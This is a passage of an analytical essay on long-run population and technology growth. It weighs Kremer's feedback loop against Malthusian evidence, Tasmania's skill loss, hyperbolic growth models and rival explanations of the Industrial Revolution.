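Kremer assumes the Malthusian half of the loop in both his test of isolated regions and his regressions. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested that half directly. If gains in output lead to a larger population, societies with better technology or land should have been more densely populated before 1500 but not richer per person.

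The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared the territories of modern countries in AD 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population density from McEvedy and Jones and income per person from Maddison. They used the number of years since most people in a place had begun to farm as a proxy for technology, because early farmers could support people who did not grow food, and their societies had more advanced writing, transport and crafts many centuries later. The regressions also controlled for latitude, continent and access to water. The table covers the countries with income figures and gives the percentage change in density and in income associated with a 1% increase in each factor.

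| Year | Countries | Years since farming: density | Years since farming: income | Land productivity: density | Land productivity: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income is. Ashraf and Galor found the same pattern when they replaced the date of farming with a direct index of technology. They also found that places whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1 gained more people over the next thousand years, but their incomes hardly differed.

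This is good evidence that better technology increases population, but no evidence that a larger population produces more ideas. As Ashraf and Galor point out, the same result would follow if technology improved for reasons unrelated to population.

The data may be biased toward this result. Where McEvedy and Jones guessed population from the type of economy, their figures would link farming to density by construction. Maddison's income estimates are close to subsistence, which leaves little room for technology to show an effect. To check the income figures, Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical ones, and the effects on income stayed small, but reweighting can't recover differences that are missing from the data.

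Ashraf and Galor also had to rule out the possibility that some hidden advantage had caused both early farming and dense population. They used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region, which affected when farming began. They assumed that this number had no other influence on density thousands of years later. With this method, a 1% longer history of farming raised density in 1500 by 2.1% in the 96 countries with the necessary data, compared with 1.4% in an ordinary regression.

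The species counts come from the same geography that Diamond used to explain why Eurasia pulled ahead. Ashraf and Galor's result therefore strengthens the main alternative to Kremer's reading of the isolated regions, because they found that useful species led to early farming, which led to better technology and denser populations. The loop may still have operated, since early farmers also had larger populations for longer. Ashraf and Galor's regressions cannot separate the effect of a head start in farming from the effect of the extra inventors that came with it.

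### Tasmania and the loss of skills

Tasmania's technology may have gone backwards, which cannot happen in Kremer's simple model. Diamond's *How to Get Rich* describes about 4,000 people cut off for 10,000 years, whose rafts became waterlogged and sank after about twelve hours. Archaeologists have found that the islanders used bone tools and ate fish when the rising sea cut them off, but had stopped doing both by around 1500 BC. Kremer noted that adding such losses to his model would allow a small population to stagnate or die out, as on Flinders Island. He thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

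In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism for the losses. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies fall short by an amount L, but results vary, with a spread s, and a lucky learner may surpass the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. Average skill z changes in each generation by

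Δz = s·(0.577 + ln N) − L,

where N is the number of people who learn from one another. If the typical shortfall is eight times the spread, skill holds steady at about 1,700 people, and if it is nine times the spread, at about 4,600. Tasmania's 4,000 people could have kept up the easier skill but would gradually have lost the harder one.

Population has a much weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Doubling N adds the same amount, 0.69·s, to the change in skill whatever the starting population, whereas in Kremer's research equation it doubles the growth rate of technology. If z is the logarithm of technology, so that a steady rise in z means steady percentage growth, population follows a version of the N·log N law from the first section, which keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in finite time. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his mechanism does not produce hyperbolic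 growth.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill in simulations where everyone does so. They also pointed out that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took a few simple steps, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to produce.

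Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that children often learn from their parents first and then copy someone better. If only a fraction of learning involves copying someone better, skill changes more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same. This answers the objection from the simulations, which excluded copying from the best altogether. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply does not address the objection about bone points. So far, one lost tool and one abandoned food are weak evidence that the island's technology as a whole declined.

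Comparisons of many societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible influence, such as the risk of food shortage. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. One covered ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania, and the other covered 45 small food-producing groups on several continents. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) likewise found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

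Henrich and colleagues objected that the negative studies used census counts, although the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours belongs to a much larger pool of learners. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to Kremer's tests, which use the populations of whole regions. Nobody has measured how many people in the Old World of 1500 could learn from one another.

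Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom, but their results also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups maintained or improved skills better than small ones. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over successive generations only when people saw one earlier participant's work, and they improved no more than when people practised alone. The extra planes may have overloaded people's memory, but this individual limit would matter less in a real society, where different people can learn different skills.

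## 1996 to 2026: other mechanisms that give the same curve

Comparisons between separate regions leave the population–technology loop plausible but unproven, so much of the case for it still rests on the shape of the world curve. Since the 1990s, physicists and other modellers have derived the same hyperbola from several different mechanisms, which weakens the shape as evidence for the loop.

### Population on its own

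In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed that the number of people added each year depends on the square of the population:

dN/dt = N²/C.

This is the simple hyperbola, with 1/C in place of the constant a. Kapitza attributed the squared term to a collective interaction across the whole human species. A population of N people contains about N²/2 pairs, so if every pair adds the same small amount to growth, growth is proportional to N².

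Most of those pairs never had any contact, and von Foerster's coalition has the same weakness. Andrey Korotayev and Artemy Malkov answered this objection in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*. They argued that by the end of the first millennium BC, societies with ploughs, iron and wheeled transport stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and ironworking had spread through all of them within a few centuries. Most of the world's people lived in that belt, and places outside it, such as Tasmania, had too few people to affect the total. This is a reasonable defence of models in which inventions spread slowly, but it does little to support Kapitza, who traced the pattern back more than a million years, long before any such network existed.

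Kapitza also changed his equation so that population would stay finite:

dN/dt = C/[(t∗ − t)² + τ²].

Yearly growth now peaks at t∗, and population levels off at πC/τ, twice its size at t∗. Kapitza first put t∗ at 2007 and later at 2000, according to Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). The world had 6.1 billion people in 2000, so the later date implies an eventual population of about 12 billion.

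Nielsen, who plotted the reciprocals of population, went further and argued that the drive to procreate, partly offset by ageing and death, produced the hyperbola without any contribution from technology.

If the drive to reproduce is the same for everyone, each person adds the same number of descendants on average, so the population grows exponentially. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to depend on the combined drive of everyone alive. But the number of strangers having children changes a couple's number of surviving children only if those strangers affect the couple's food, health or safety. Nielsen's derivation leaves out the mechanism that would create this dependence.

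The record also suggests that survival mattered more than procreation. In Kremer's series the growth rate rose about 450-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, and birth rates could not have risen nearly that much. At the early growth rate of 0.0045% a year, births and deaths almost cancelled out, so the rate could rise enormously once fewer people died young. Korotayev and Malkov found that death rates in 1960 were clearly lower in richer countries, at least up to about $3,500 a year per person. Nielsen's derivation therefore restates the growth law instead of explaining it.

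### Two quantities that feed each other

Korotayev, Malkov and Daria Khaltourina built their model on a second variable. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, gives its two equations:

dN/dt = a·(b·T − N)·N

dT/dt = c·N·T.

Here T is technology and b·T is the number of people it can support. Population grows towards that ceiling, and people raise the ceiling by improving technology. As long as population stays close to the ceiling, both grow at a rate of about c·N a year, which again gives the simple hyperbola. The model is essentially Kremer's loop with a delay, and it accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962.

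The modellers also wrote a version with a third equation, for the share of people who can read. In this version, population growth is multiplied by the illiterate share, so it stops when everyone is literate. Literacy was so low for most of history that the third equation makes little difference before the twentieth century. The 99% figure comes from the two-equation version.

Korotayev and Malkov then replaced technology with something they could measure, the surplus S, meaning income per person above the level at which population stays constant:

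dN/dt = a·S·N

dS/dt = b·N·S.

As in the version of Kremer's model where population adjusts with a lag, faster improvement in technology keeps income further above subsistence. If the rate of improvement rises in proportion to population, N, then so does the surplus per person, S, and total surplus, S·N, follows the squared hyperbola that fits output.

Korotayev and Malkov tested this on Angus Maddison's estimates and found that surplus and population rose together, with an R² of 0.98 for AD 1 to 2002. The early part of the test is weak because Maddison largely assumed that ancient incomes were close to subsistence. The model starts in AD 1 with a surplus of only $4.23, the difference between Maddison's income estimate of about $444 and the $440 they chose as the zero-growth level.

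The printed constants (a = 0.0000114, with b about 4% lower) also cannot produce the reported fit, because they make the model's population reach infinity around 1600. Lowering a to about 0.000009 moves that date to about 2020, so a misprint is likely. Even with that correction, setting the zero-growth level at $400, Maddison's own figure for subsistence, would move the date to about AD 1000 if nothing else changed.

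### Why the equations converge

These models resemble one another for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose that population grows at a rate proportional to some quantity X, and X grows at a rate proportional to population:

dN/dt = p·X·N

dX/dt = q·N·X.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dX/dN = q/p. X is therefore a straight-line function of N, and the growth rate of population is

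(dN/dt)/N = q·N + k,

where k is a constant that depends on the starting values. X has dropped out. It could be technology, surplus income or anything else that grows in step with population. As Yakovenko points out, Corsi and Sornette wrote the same two equations for a speculative bubble, with the price of an asset in place of X and the money invested in it in place of N.

The table shows the growth rates that several models imply, with N in billions. The last row uses the corrected value of a.

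| Model | What grows along with population | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's simple model | Technology | 0.52% × N |
| Yakovenko, to 1700 | Knowledge, technology, living standards | 0.036% + 0.092% × N |
| Yakovenko, from 1700 | Use of fossil fuels | 0.17% + 0.38% × N |
| Korotayev and Malkov, from AD 1 | Surplus income | −0.20% + 0.87% × N |

The sign of k matters most when there are few people. If k is positive, a small population grows exponentially at first, then faster. If k is negative, the curve has a minimum population. Korotayev and Malkov's equations, run backwards from AD 1, give a population that falls toward 226 million but never below it, so the equations cannot describe the rise from a few million.

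Johansen and Sornette showed that feedback between technology and capital can produce a singularity even with a constant population. In the notation used for the research equation, their model is

dA/dt = b·A^φ·K^λ

dK/dt = s·A^(1−α)·K^α,

where K is the stock of tools, buildings and machines and λ measures how much capital helps research. Technology alone reaches infinity only if φ is above 1. With capital, it is enough that φ + λ is above 1. If both are 0.6, for example, technology would grow ever more slowly in percentage terms with a fixed capital stock, but together the two explode.

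This weakens Kremer's case that a model without people needs an implausibly high φ. But his evidence from the twentieth century still applies, because a capital loop strong enough to produce explosive growth should have kept speeding up growth in rich countries, and it did not.

In 2014 Andreas Hüsler and Sornette applied a model with coupled population, capital and technology to data on population and carbon dioxide. They found that population growth slowed after about 1960 from faster than exponential to roughly exponential, while the rise in carbon dioxide was most likely still accelerating in 2009. Such a long divergence is hard to explain if the two simply drive each other.

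### What a high R² is worth

Most of these models have an R² above 0.99, but that may not be decisive. Korotayev and Malkov also fitted a simple and a squared hyperbola to Maddison's population and output series for AD 1 to 1973. The last two columns of the table compare each curve's value for AD 1 with Maddison's estimate.

| Series and curve | R² | Infinity in | Curve, AD 1 | Maddison, AD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
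| Population, simple | 0.9991 | 2014 | 81 million | 231 million |
| Population, squared | 0.9963 | 2065 | 8 million | 231 million |
| Output, simple | 0.9956 | 1987 | $115 billion | $103 billion |
| Output, squared | 0.9986 | 2006 | $4.4 billion | $103 billion |

A curve that implies a world population of eight million in AD 1 still accounts for 99.6% of the variation in population. The preferred output curve implies that people in AD 1 lived on $19 a year.

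As with Birchenall's curves, the early populations are too small to affect R² much, and most of the variation in the data comes from the last few points. Any curve that climbs steeply at the right time gets a high R², however badly it misses the first 1,500 years. The tiny p-values reported with these fits are also weak evidence, because successive population totals are not independent observations. Fitting growth rates or forecasting years outside the sample would be a much harder test.

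Johansen and Sornette recognised part of this problem, calling direct fits "highly degenerate" because very different combinations of exponent and singularity date fit almost equally well. They therefore fixed the date and estimated only 1/β, the power of (t∗ − t) with which population rises. Yakovenko reports the exponents as 0.88 for a singularity in 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050.

The growth rate along such a curve is the exponent divided by the years remaining until the curve becomes infinite. In 1962 all three combinations give 1.3% a year, so a later date offsets a higher exponent. Actual growth at the time was about 2%.

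When Johansen and Sornette let the date of the singularity vary as well, the best fit moved to 2078, with an exponent of 1.9. They then added oscillations that become shorter as the singularity approaches, which cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and gave a date of 2052 ± 10. But the oscillating formula has seven adjustable numbers instead of four, and there were few data points to fit. They also noted that compilers had produced the figures for past centuries with statistical models of their own. Oscillations in those figures are therefore weak evidence that historical growth oscillated.

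### Yakovenko's two curves

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found that a single curve was not enough. He used HYDE for the years before 1800 and more recent compilations after that, ending with the World Bank's figures up to 2023. He fitted

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T is the time in which a small population would multiply by about 2.7. The first term gives exponential growth and the second gives the hyperbola, which takes over once N is larger than C/T.

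One set of constants fits population from 10,000 BC to about 1700, with T at 2,800 years and C/T at 390 million people. Another fits from 1700 to 2000, with T at 593 years, C/T at 443 million people and a singularity in 2030. The curves cross in 1693, at 580 million people. At that size, population grows 0.09% a year on the first curve and 0.39% on the second. If population had stayed on the first curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

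The text of Yakovenko's article gives the early time constant as 2,800 years, but the abstract gives 2,080, as did his web page, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, in February 2026. Only 2,800 is consistent with his other numbers, including his date of 1191 for when the early curve reaches 390 million, so 2,080 seems to be 2,800 with two digits swapped.

The jump around 1700 also appears in HYDE's growth rates, which are more than five times as high in the eighteenth century as in the seven centuries before it. The smooth early curve is less secure. It rises from 190 million people in AD 1 to 342 million in 1000, growing nearly twice as fast as HYDE's central estimates and smoothing over most of the long stall. Still, a fourfold jump in a supposed constant is a serious problem for the view that one unchanging law held from the first farmers to the 1960s. It is less of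 a problem for the feedback loop, since something could have raised research productivity or the number of people a given technology could feed.

### Fossil fuels as the second cause

Yakovenko attributes the jump to coal and later oil. People had previously relied on recent plant growth for food, animal feed and most of their heat, so land limited all three. Fossil fuels are plant and animal remains that accumulated over millions of years, and burning them loosens this limit. In his equations, fuel use lets population grow and a larger population extracts more fuel. He measures fuel use by the carbon dioxide in the air, which rose nearly linearly with population between 1700 and 2000, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people.

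Fossil fuel use is a sensible candidate for what changed, but the straight line between population and carbon dioxide is poor evidence for it. Two series that both rise steeply after 1800 will lie close to a line even if neither causes the other, and more people would burn more fuel even if fuel did nothing for population growth. Population growth also sped up too early for fossil fuel to explain it. China's population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century, when coal use was still small and concentrated in Britain. Some of the early rise in carbon dioxide came from clearing forests for farmland, which is a result of population growth.

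The equations also conflict with Yakovenko's own numbers. They make the growth rate of population proportional to excess carbon dioxide, which nearly doubled between 1960 and 2000 along his line. The growth rate should therefore have nearly doubled, but it fell by about a third. Energy could still have raised the ceiling on population after 1800, but carbon dioxide is a bad measure of the size of that effect.

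### The peak of 8.23 billion

Yakovenko replaced t∗ − t with the square root of (t∗ − t)² + τ² to avoid the singularity. The resulting curve is almost exactly a hyperbola until the twentieth century, then bends to a peak at t∗. With τ = 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to about 7 billion by 2050.

The population has already reached that peak. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses the United Nations' 2024 projections, which put the population at 8.23 billion in 2025. The population was about 8.3 billion in November 2026. Yakovenko used the World Bank's slightly lower series, but that stood at 8.2 billion in mid-2025 and was growing by 0.9% a year, so it should have passed 8.23 billion in 2026 too. In his formula, growth had already slowed to 0.4% in 2025. Only the lower U.S. Census Bureau projection, 8.2 billion for July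 2026, leaves doubt that the population has passed his maximum.

The United Nations' median projection is 9.66 billion people in 2050, with a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. For the population to fall to 7 billion by 2050, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 60 million a year from 2030. Births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. Yakovenko argues that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier and that a delay of a decade or two would hardly matter on the scale of history, but the discrepancy is half a century.

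The date and the fall follow from the shape of the formula, not from evidence about births. The formula is nearly symmetrical around t∗, so population must shrink after 2030 much as it grew before. It also always lies below the hyperbola from which it starts, so to fit the recent data he has to choose a hyperbola that runs above them and therefore reaches infinity early. Kapitza's formula matches the same historical hyperbola but then levels off near 12 billion. We cannot tell from two centuries of accelerating growth which of these endings is right.

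### One feedback equation for every regime

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, tried to cover every period with one equation:

dy/dt = (y/τ)·e^(K·y),

where y is population relative to its size at the start of the period. If K is zero, growth is exponential. If K is positive, growth speeds up as population rises and ends in a singularity, and if K is negative, it slows down. For small K·y, a negative K gives something close to the logistic curve and a positive K gives the equation that Yakovenko used.

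The full equation does not pass through a long period of simple hyperbolic growth, because the approximation holds only when K·y is much smaller than 1. The hyperbola appears only when the N² term outweighs the exponential one, which requires K·y to be much larger than 1.

The physicists also estimated a new K for each period, obtaining 0.062 for 1780 to 1948 (R² = 0.59), 0.072 for 1929 to 1978 (R² = 0.25) and −0.032 for 1970 to 2023 (R² = 0.85). Even the highest R² is misleading. Population rose about 2.2-fold between 1970 and 2023, so a K of −0.032 lowers the growth rate by only about 4%, whereas the actual rate fell by more than half.

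The paper's most dramatic scenario, in which the population halves by 2064, depends on the extra assumption that Earth's capacity suddenly drops to two billion.

The equation originally described how glasses relax after a disturbance. Zaccone, Ginzburg and colleagues (2026), in *The Trachenko–Zaccone equation*, derive K for glass from the way earlier rearrangements of atoms make later ones harder or easier. They say that glass and human populations work differently and share only the mathematical form, so K has no independent derivation for population. Zaccone and Trachenko treat it as a single number for all social, economic and environmental influences, so a change in K describes a change in growth without explaining it.

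Zaccone and colleagues later fitted the same equation to the United Nations' projection for 2025 to 2050, with a typical error of about five million people. Measured per billion people, the feedback in this fit is nearly fifty times as strong as in the fit to 1970–2023. Population in the equation rises forever if the parameters stay constant, so they had to take the peak in the 2080s from the UN's demographers, who project births and deaths separately.

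## 1998 to 2026: was the Industrial Revolution the loop's result or a separate event

Within about two centuries, income per person in north-western Europe went from nearly flat to growing steadily, and other regions followed. This is the hardest part of the record to explain with a single mechanism, because the change began in a small part of the world and raised income, which stays fixed at ȳ in Kremer's simple model. The population–technology loop needs an addition to produce an industrial revolution, and the dispute is about whether that addition is part of the loop or a separate cause.

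### What changed

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, calculated that the English real wage in 1264 was the same as the average for 1750–1800. Wages were more than 50% higher between 1410 and 1510, when plague had left the population about a third below its trend, as Malthus's theory implies. Between 1780 and 1989, British output per hour of work rose 22-fold.

Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997) traces the change in Western Europe. Output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820. Population growth took up two thirds of the gain in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. As technology improved faster, population gradually stopped absorbing the gains, growing 40% as fast as output between 1820 and 1870 and only 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990.

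Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, denied that any of this needs a separate explanation. He found no bend at the Industrial Revolution in world population or in Maddison's output figures, even those for the United Kingdom. He argued that the apparent take-off in income per person comes from dividing one hyperbola, output, by another, population.

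Dividing output by population does produce a late, steep rise, but only because the two follow different hyperbolas, and that difference needs explaining. The lack of a bend in the output curve is also weak evidence that the Industrial Revolution had no effect. If shortages of land and wood were about to slow growth in the eighteenth century, coal and steam may have kept output on its existing curve.

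### Schooling as the trigger

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil kept the idea that a larger population improves technology faster, and added parents who decide how many children to have and how much schooling to give each. They took their explanation of why schooling is valuable from the economist Theodore Schultz. Where farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and schooling helps people judge the new methods.

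In the model, technology improves from one generation to the next at a rate

g = g(e, L),

which rises with the schooling e of the working generation and with the population L. Parents pay for no schooling while g is below a threshold ĝ. Above the threshold, the faster technology improves, the more schooling they choose.

Suppose that parents school their children only when technology improves by more than 5% a generation, and that 100 million people without schooling improve it by 1%. Nobody goes to school, and population grows slowly in step with technology, so income stays flat. Population growth gradually raises the rate of improvement, which passes 5% at, say, a billion people. Parents then start to school their children, who grow up to improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable to the next generation. The economy can no longer remain without schooling, and it moves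 to high schooling and fast progress without any outside event to start the process.

The same choices explain why population first grows faster and then more slowly. Poor parents spend most of their time earning a bare living, so higher wages free time for more children. Once income is high enough, parents spend a fixed share of their time on children. If that share is 24% and a child without schooling takes 20% of a parent's time, each parent has 1.2 children (in the model every child has one parent). If schooling raises the time per child to 24%, each parent has one child and population stops growing. Kremer had assumed that richer people have fewer children, whereas Galor and Weil derive the fall in births from the faster progress caused by a large population.

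Galor and Weil's model is the strongest attempt to explain the Industrial Revolution and the growth before it as one process, but population is less essential to it than it seems. They acknowledge that if schooling became more valuable with the level of technology, rather than with the speed of its improvement, growth would take off even with a constant population. They preferred their own assumption because the alternative requires new technology to have favoured skilled workers throughout history, and parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled ones.

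The timing of schooling in England also fits the mechanism better in the later nineteenth century than at the start of industrialization. People born between 1801 and 1805 spent 2.3 years in school on average, those born in the mid-1850s spent 5.2, and those born around 1900 spent 9.1. The first generations of factory workers therefore had little schooling, and most of the increase came after industry was well established. Galor and Weil also specified only the general shapes of their functions, so the model predicts the order of events but not when they happen.

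### What inventors earn

Jones quantified a model with the same two-way link between people and ideas. His research equation includes only the people who work on new ideas, and their number depends on π, the share of output that goes to pay inventors. Patents, prizes and royal patronage raise π. Secure property rights in general also raise it, because a patent is worth little if its owner cannot safely sell the product. If π doubles, the share of the workforce looking for ideas doubles.

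In Jones's simulation, people in the twentieth century produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as people did in 25,000 BC. He divided the increase among its sources. The last column of the table converts each factor into doublings, which makes the shares easier to compare.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More people | 108 | 6.8 |
| Earlier ideas make new ones easier to find | 4 | 2.0 |
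| Larger share of output for inventors | 245 | 7.9 |

The loop accounts for the first two rows, which together make up a little over half of the doublings. The largest single contribution comes from π, which the model takes as given.

Jones inferred the changes in π rather than observing them. He added them, along with temporary losses of productivity such as a war or famine might cause, because the model could not otherwise match the population record exactly. The factor of 245 therefore includes anything that made people more inventive, such as better communication or the rise of science, and it depends on the other assumptions. If earlier ideas had helped new research twice as strongly on a logarithmic scale, the second factor would be 16 instead of 4, and π would have needed to rise only about 61-fold. The causes in the rows also overlap, because better rewards led to more ideas, which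 fed more people. Part of the factor of 108 is therefore a result of π.

Jones found that something like an industrial revolution was bound to happen for a range of parameter values, but that its date was very sensitive to those values. In his model, it would have come more than 300 years later without the improvement in property rights that he inferred for the twentieth century. A change after 1900 can have this effect because he defines an industrial revolution as large, sustained increases in living standards, most of which came after 1900. In a 1998 model by the economist Robert Lucas, industrialisation could not happen at all without an outside change in the returns to education. Jones thought historians might find such an outside cause entirely appropriate, though economic theorists might dislike it.

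### Production without land

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott derived the transition from a single process in which population does not affect technology. Their economy has two ways of making the same good. Family farms use land, labour and capital, and factories use only labour and capital. Productivity improves at a constant rate in each, for reasons outside the model.

At first, improvements in farming increase the population and leave wages constant, and at those wages a factory would lose money. But the potential productivity of factories keeps rising while their costs stay the same, so they eventually break even. Labour and capital then start moving out of farming. Population growth no longer reduces income as strongly, because land does not limit factory output, and living standards begin to rise.

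This transition is inevitable as long as factory productivity improves at all, even if people's preferences and government policy don't change. Its date depends on how fast productivity improves. If a factory at first needs to become ten times as productive to break even, it takes about 2,300 years at an improvement of 0.1% a year and about 1,150 years at 0.2%. Hansen and Prescott offered the model as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution in the published version, *Malthus to Solow* (2002).

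One weakness of Hansen and Prescott's model is that factory technology has to improve for centuries while nobody uses it. This could represent the slow growth of knowledge about metals, gears and pumps, but the model contains no people who acquire that knowledge. It also cannot account for the earlier acceleration in population growth, because its population grows at a constant rate before the transition. In Kremer's series, the growth rate rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and the late eighteenth century. The loop explains this acceleration better than it explains the escape from land, and the reverse is true of Hansen and Prescott's model.

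Evidence on land supports their account of the escape. The value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. Three economists have measured the same change in England during the rise of industry.

### Dating the start in England

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using two of the best-measured series for the period, wages and population. In Kremer's notation, with T for land, a worker's wage is

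wage = α·A·(T/p)^(1−α).

A larger population lowers the wage because each person has less land to work, and better technology raises the wage. Given the wage, the population and the exponent on land, 1−α, one can solve for technology A.

The Black Death provides a way to estimate the exponent because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave a value of 0.70, so a 1% smaller population raised wages by about 0.7%. A fuller model that includes capital gave 0.54. Both are well above the one third that Kremer considered a generous estimate. At 0.54, a doubling of technology eventually supports 3.6 times as many people, compared with eight times at one third, so the Malthusian half of the loop amplifies progress less than he supposed.

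In 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300, which implies that productivity was the same too. Afterwards population and wages rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

These estimates allow a rough check on the loop. In Kremer's regression, each additional billion people is associated with 0.524 percentage points more population growth a year. With an exponent of 0.54 on land, this corresponds to about 0.28 points more productivity growth. The table applies that figure to his estimates of world population and compares the result with the English estimates and their 95% ranges.

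| Period | Average world population | Productivity growth per decade implied by the loop | English estimate per decade | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0.40 billion | 1.1% | 0% | −1% to 1% |
| 1600–1800 | 0.65 billion | 1.8% | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| 1810–1860 | 1.1 billion | 3.1% | 5% | 3% to 8% |

The loop does surprisingly well on the size of the increase. It implies a rise of about two percentage points from the first period to the last, compared with five in England. But the implied rise is gradual, with no particular change around 1600. The comparison also makes the loop look better than it should, because the middle columns give a rate for the whole world and England was not typical.

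The most likely single date for the change is 1600, but the simplest version of the estimates gives only a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 also does not rule out very slow progress. World population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which Bouscasse and colleagues convert to productivity growth of 0.4% a decade, well within their margin of error.

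They also found that land mattered much less after 1760, with its exponent in the production function falling from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. Steam engines burning coal could do work that had previously required land for animal feed and firewood. When they held the exponent constant, productivity appeared to grow by 16% a decade after 1800 instead of 5%. Much of what looks like a burst of invention is therefore a decline in dependence on land. This is close to the mechanism of Hansen and Prescott, except that it depended on a particular fuel. A larger population might have invented the steam engine sooner, but Britain's coal deposits did not depend on population.

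The estimates give weaker support for the other half of the loop, in which better technology allows a larger population. A doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. This response is fast enough to hold income down over thousands of years but not over two or three centuries, so even modest progress could raise wages for a long time.

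In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the rise in wages depends on the rate of progress divided by both the exponent on land and the strength of the population response. At 2% progress a decade, wages would eventually settle between 50% and 240% above their level without progress. They think this can account for the long prosperous periods of ancient Greece, Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age, which ended when progress faltered. It also means that rising income in seventeenth-century England was not yet an industrial revolution, because something had to keep income rising.

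### Wages, coal, colonies and culture

Historians have offered several explanations for that. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was more profitable in Britain than elsewhere to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. This would explain the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the coke-fired smelting furnace. However, the high eighteenth-century wages he points to were a product of growth in the seventeenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues think his theory helps to explain how growth continued and what direction it took, but they look elsewhere for its origin.

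Joel Mokyr, also an economic historian, gives more weight to knowledge and culture. On his account, growth began when educated Europeans came to believe that science could improve human life and put science to practical use. Movable-type printing spread after 1450, books became far cheaper, and English literacy rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. These changes fit a start around 1600 and give some support to Galor and Weil's view that education played an early role. They would also fit a start in 1550 or 1700, because a change in beliefs has no clear date.

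The historian Kenneth Pomeranz concluded that the richest regions of China kept pace with Europe until the late eighteenth century. He argued that Britain then pulled ahead because it had coal within reach of its industries and because colonies in the Americas supplied goods that would otherwise have needed European land. He called this extra land "ghost acres". Galor and Weil included the idea in their own account, in which imported grain and emigration relieved the shortage of land after income had begun to rise quickly and before birth rates fell. This may have let Europe escape before population growth used up the gains. The imports and migration they describe date from the nineteenth century, so they cannot explain why productivity began to grow two hundred years earlier.

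The new dating is hardest to reconcile with explanations that begin with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained power over the Crown and, according to the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, made property secure. In the simplest estimates, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and it grew only slightly faster afterwards. It grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810.

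Bouscasse and colleagues list many remaining candidates, including the Reformation, the end of serfdom, farmers' stronger rights to their land, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of that trade. All of these changes came before or around 1600 in the same country, so this one case cannot show which of them mattered, or whether growth needed all of them.

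### Six hard steps

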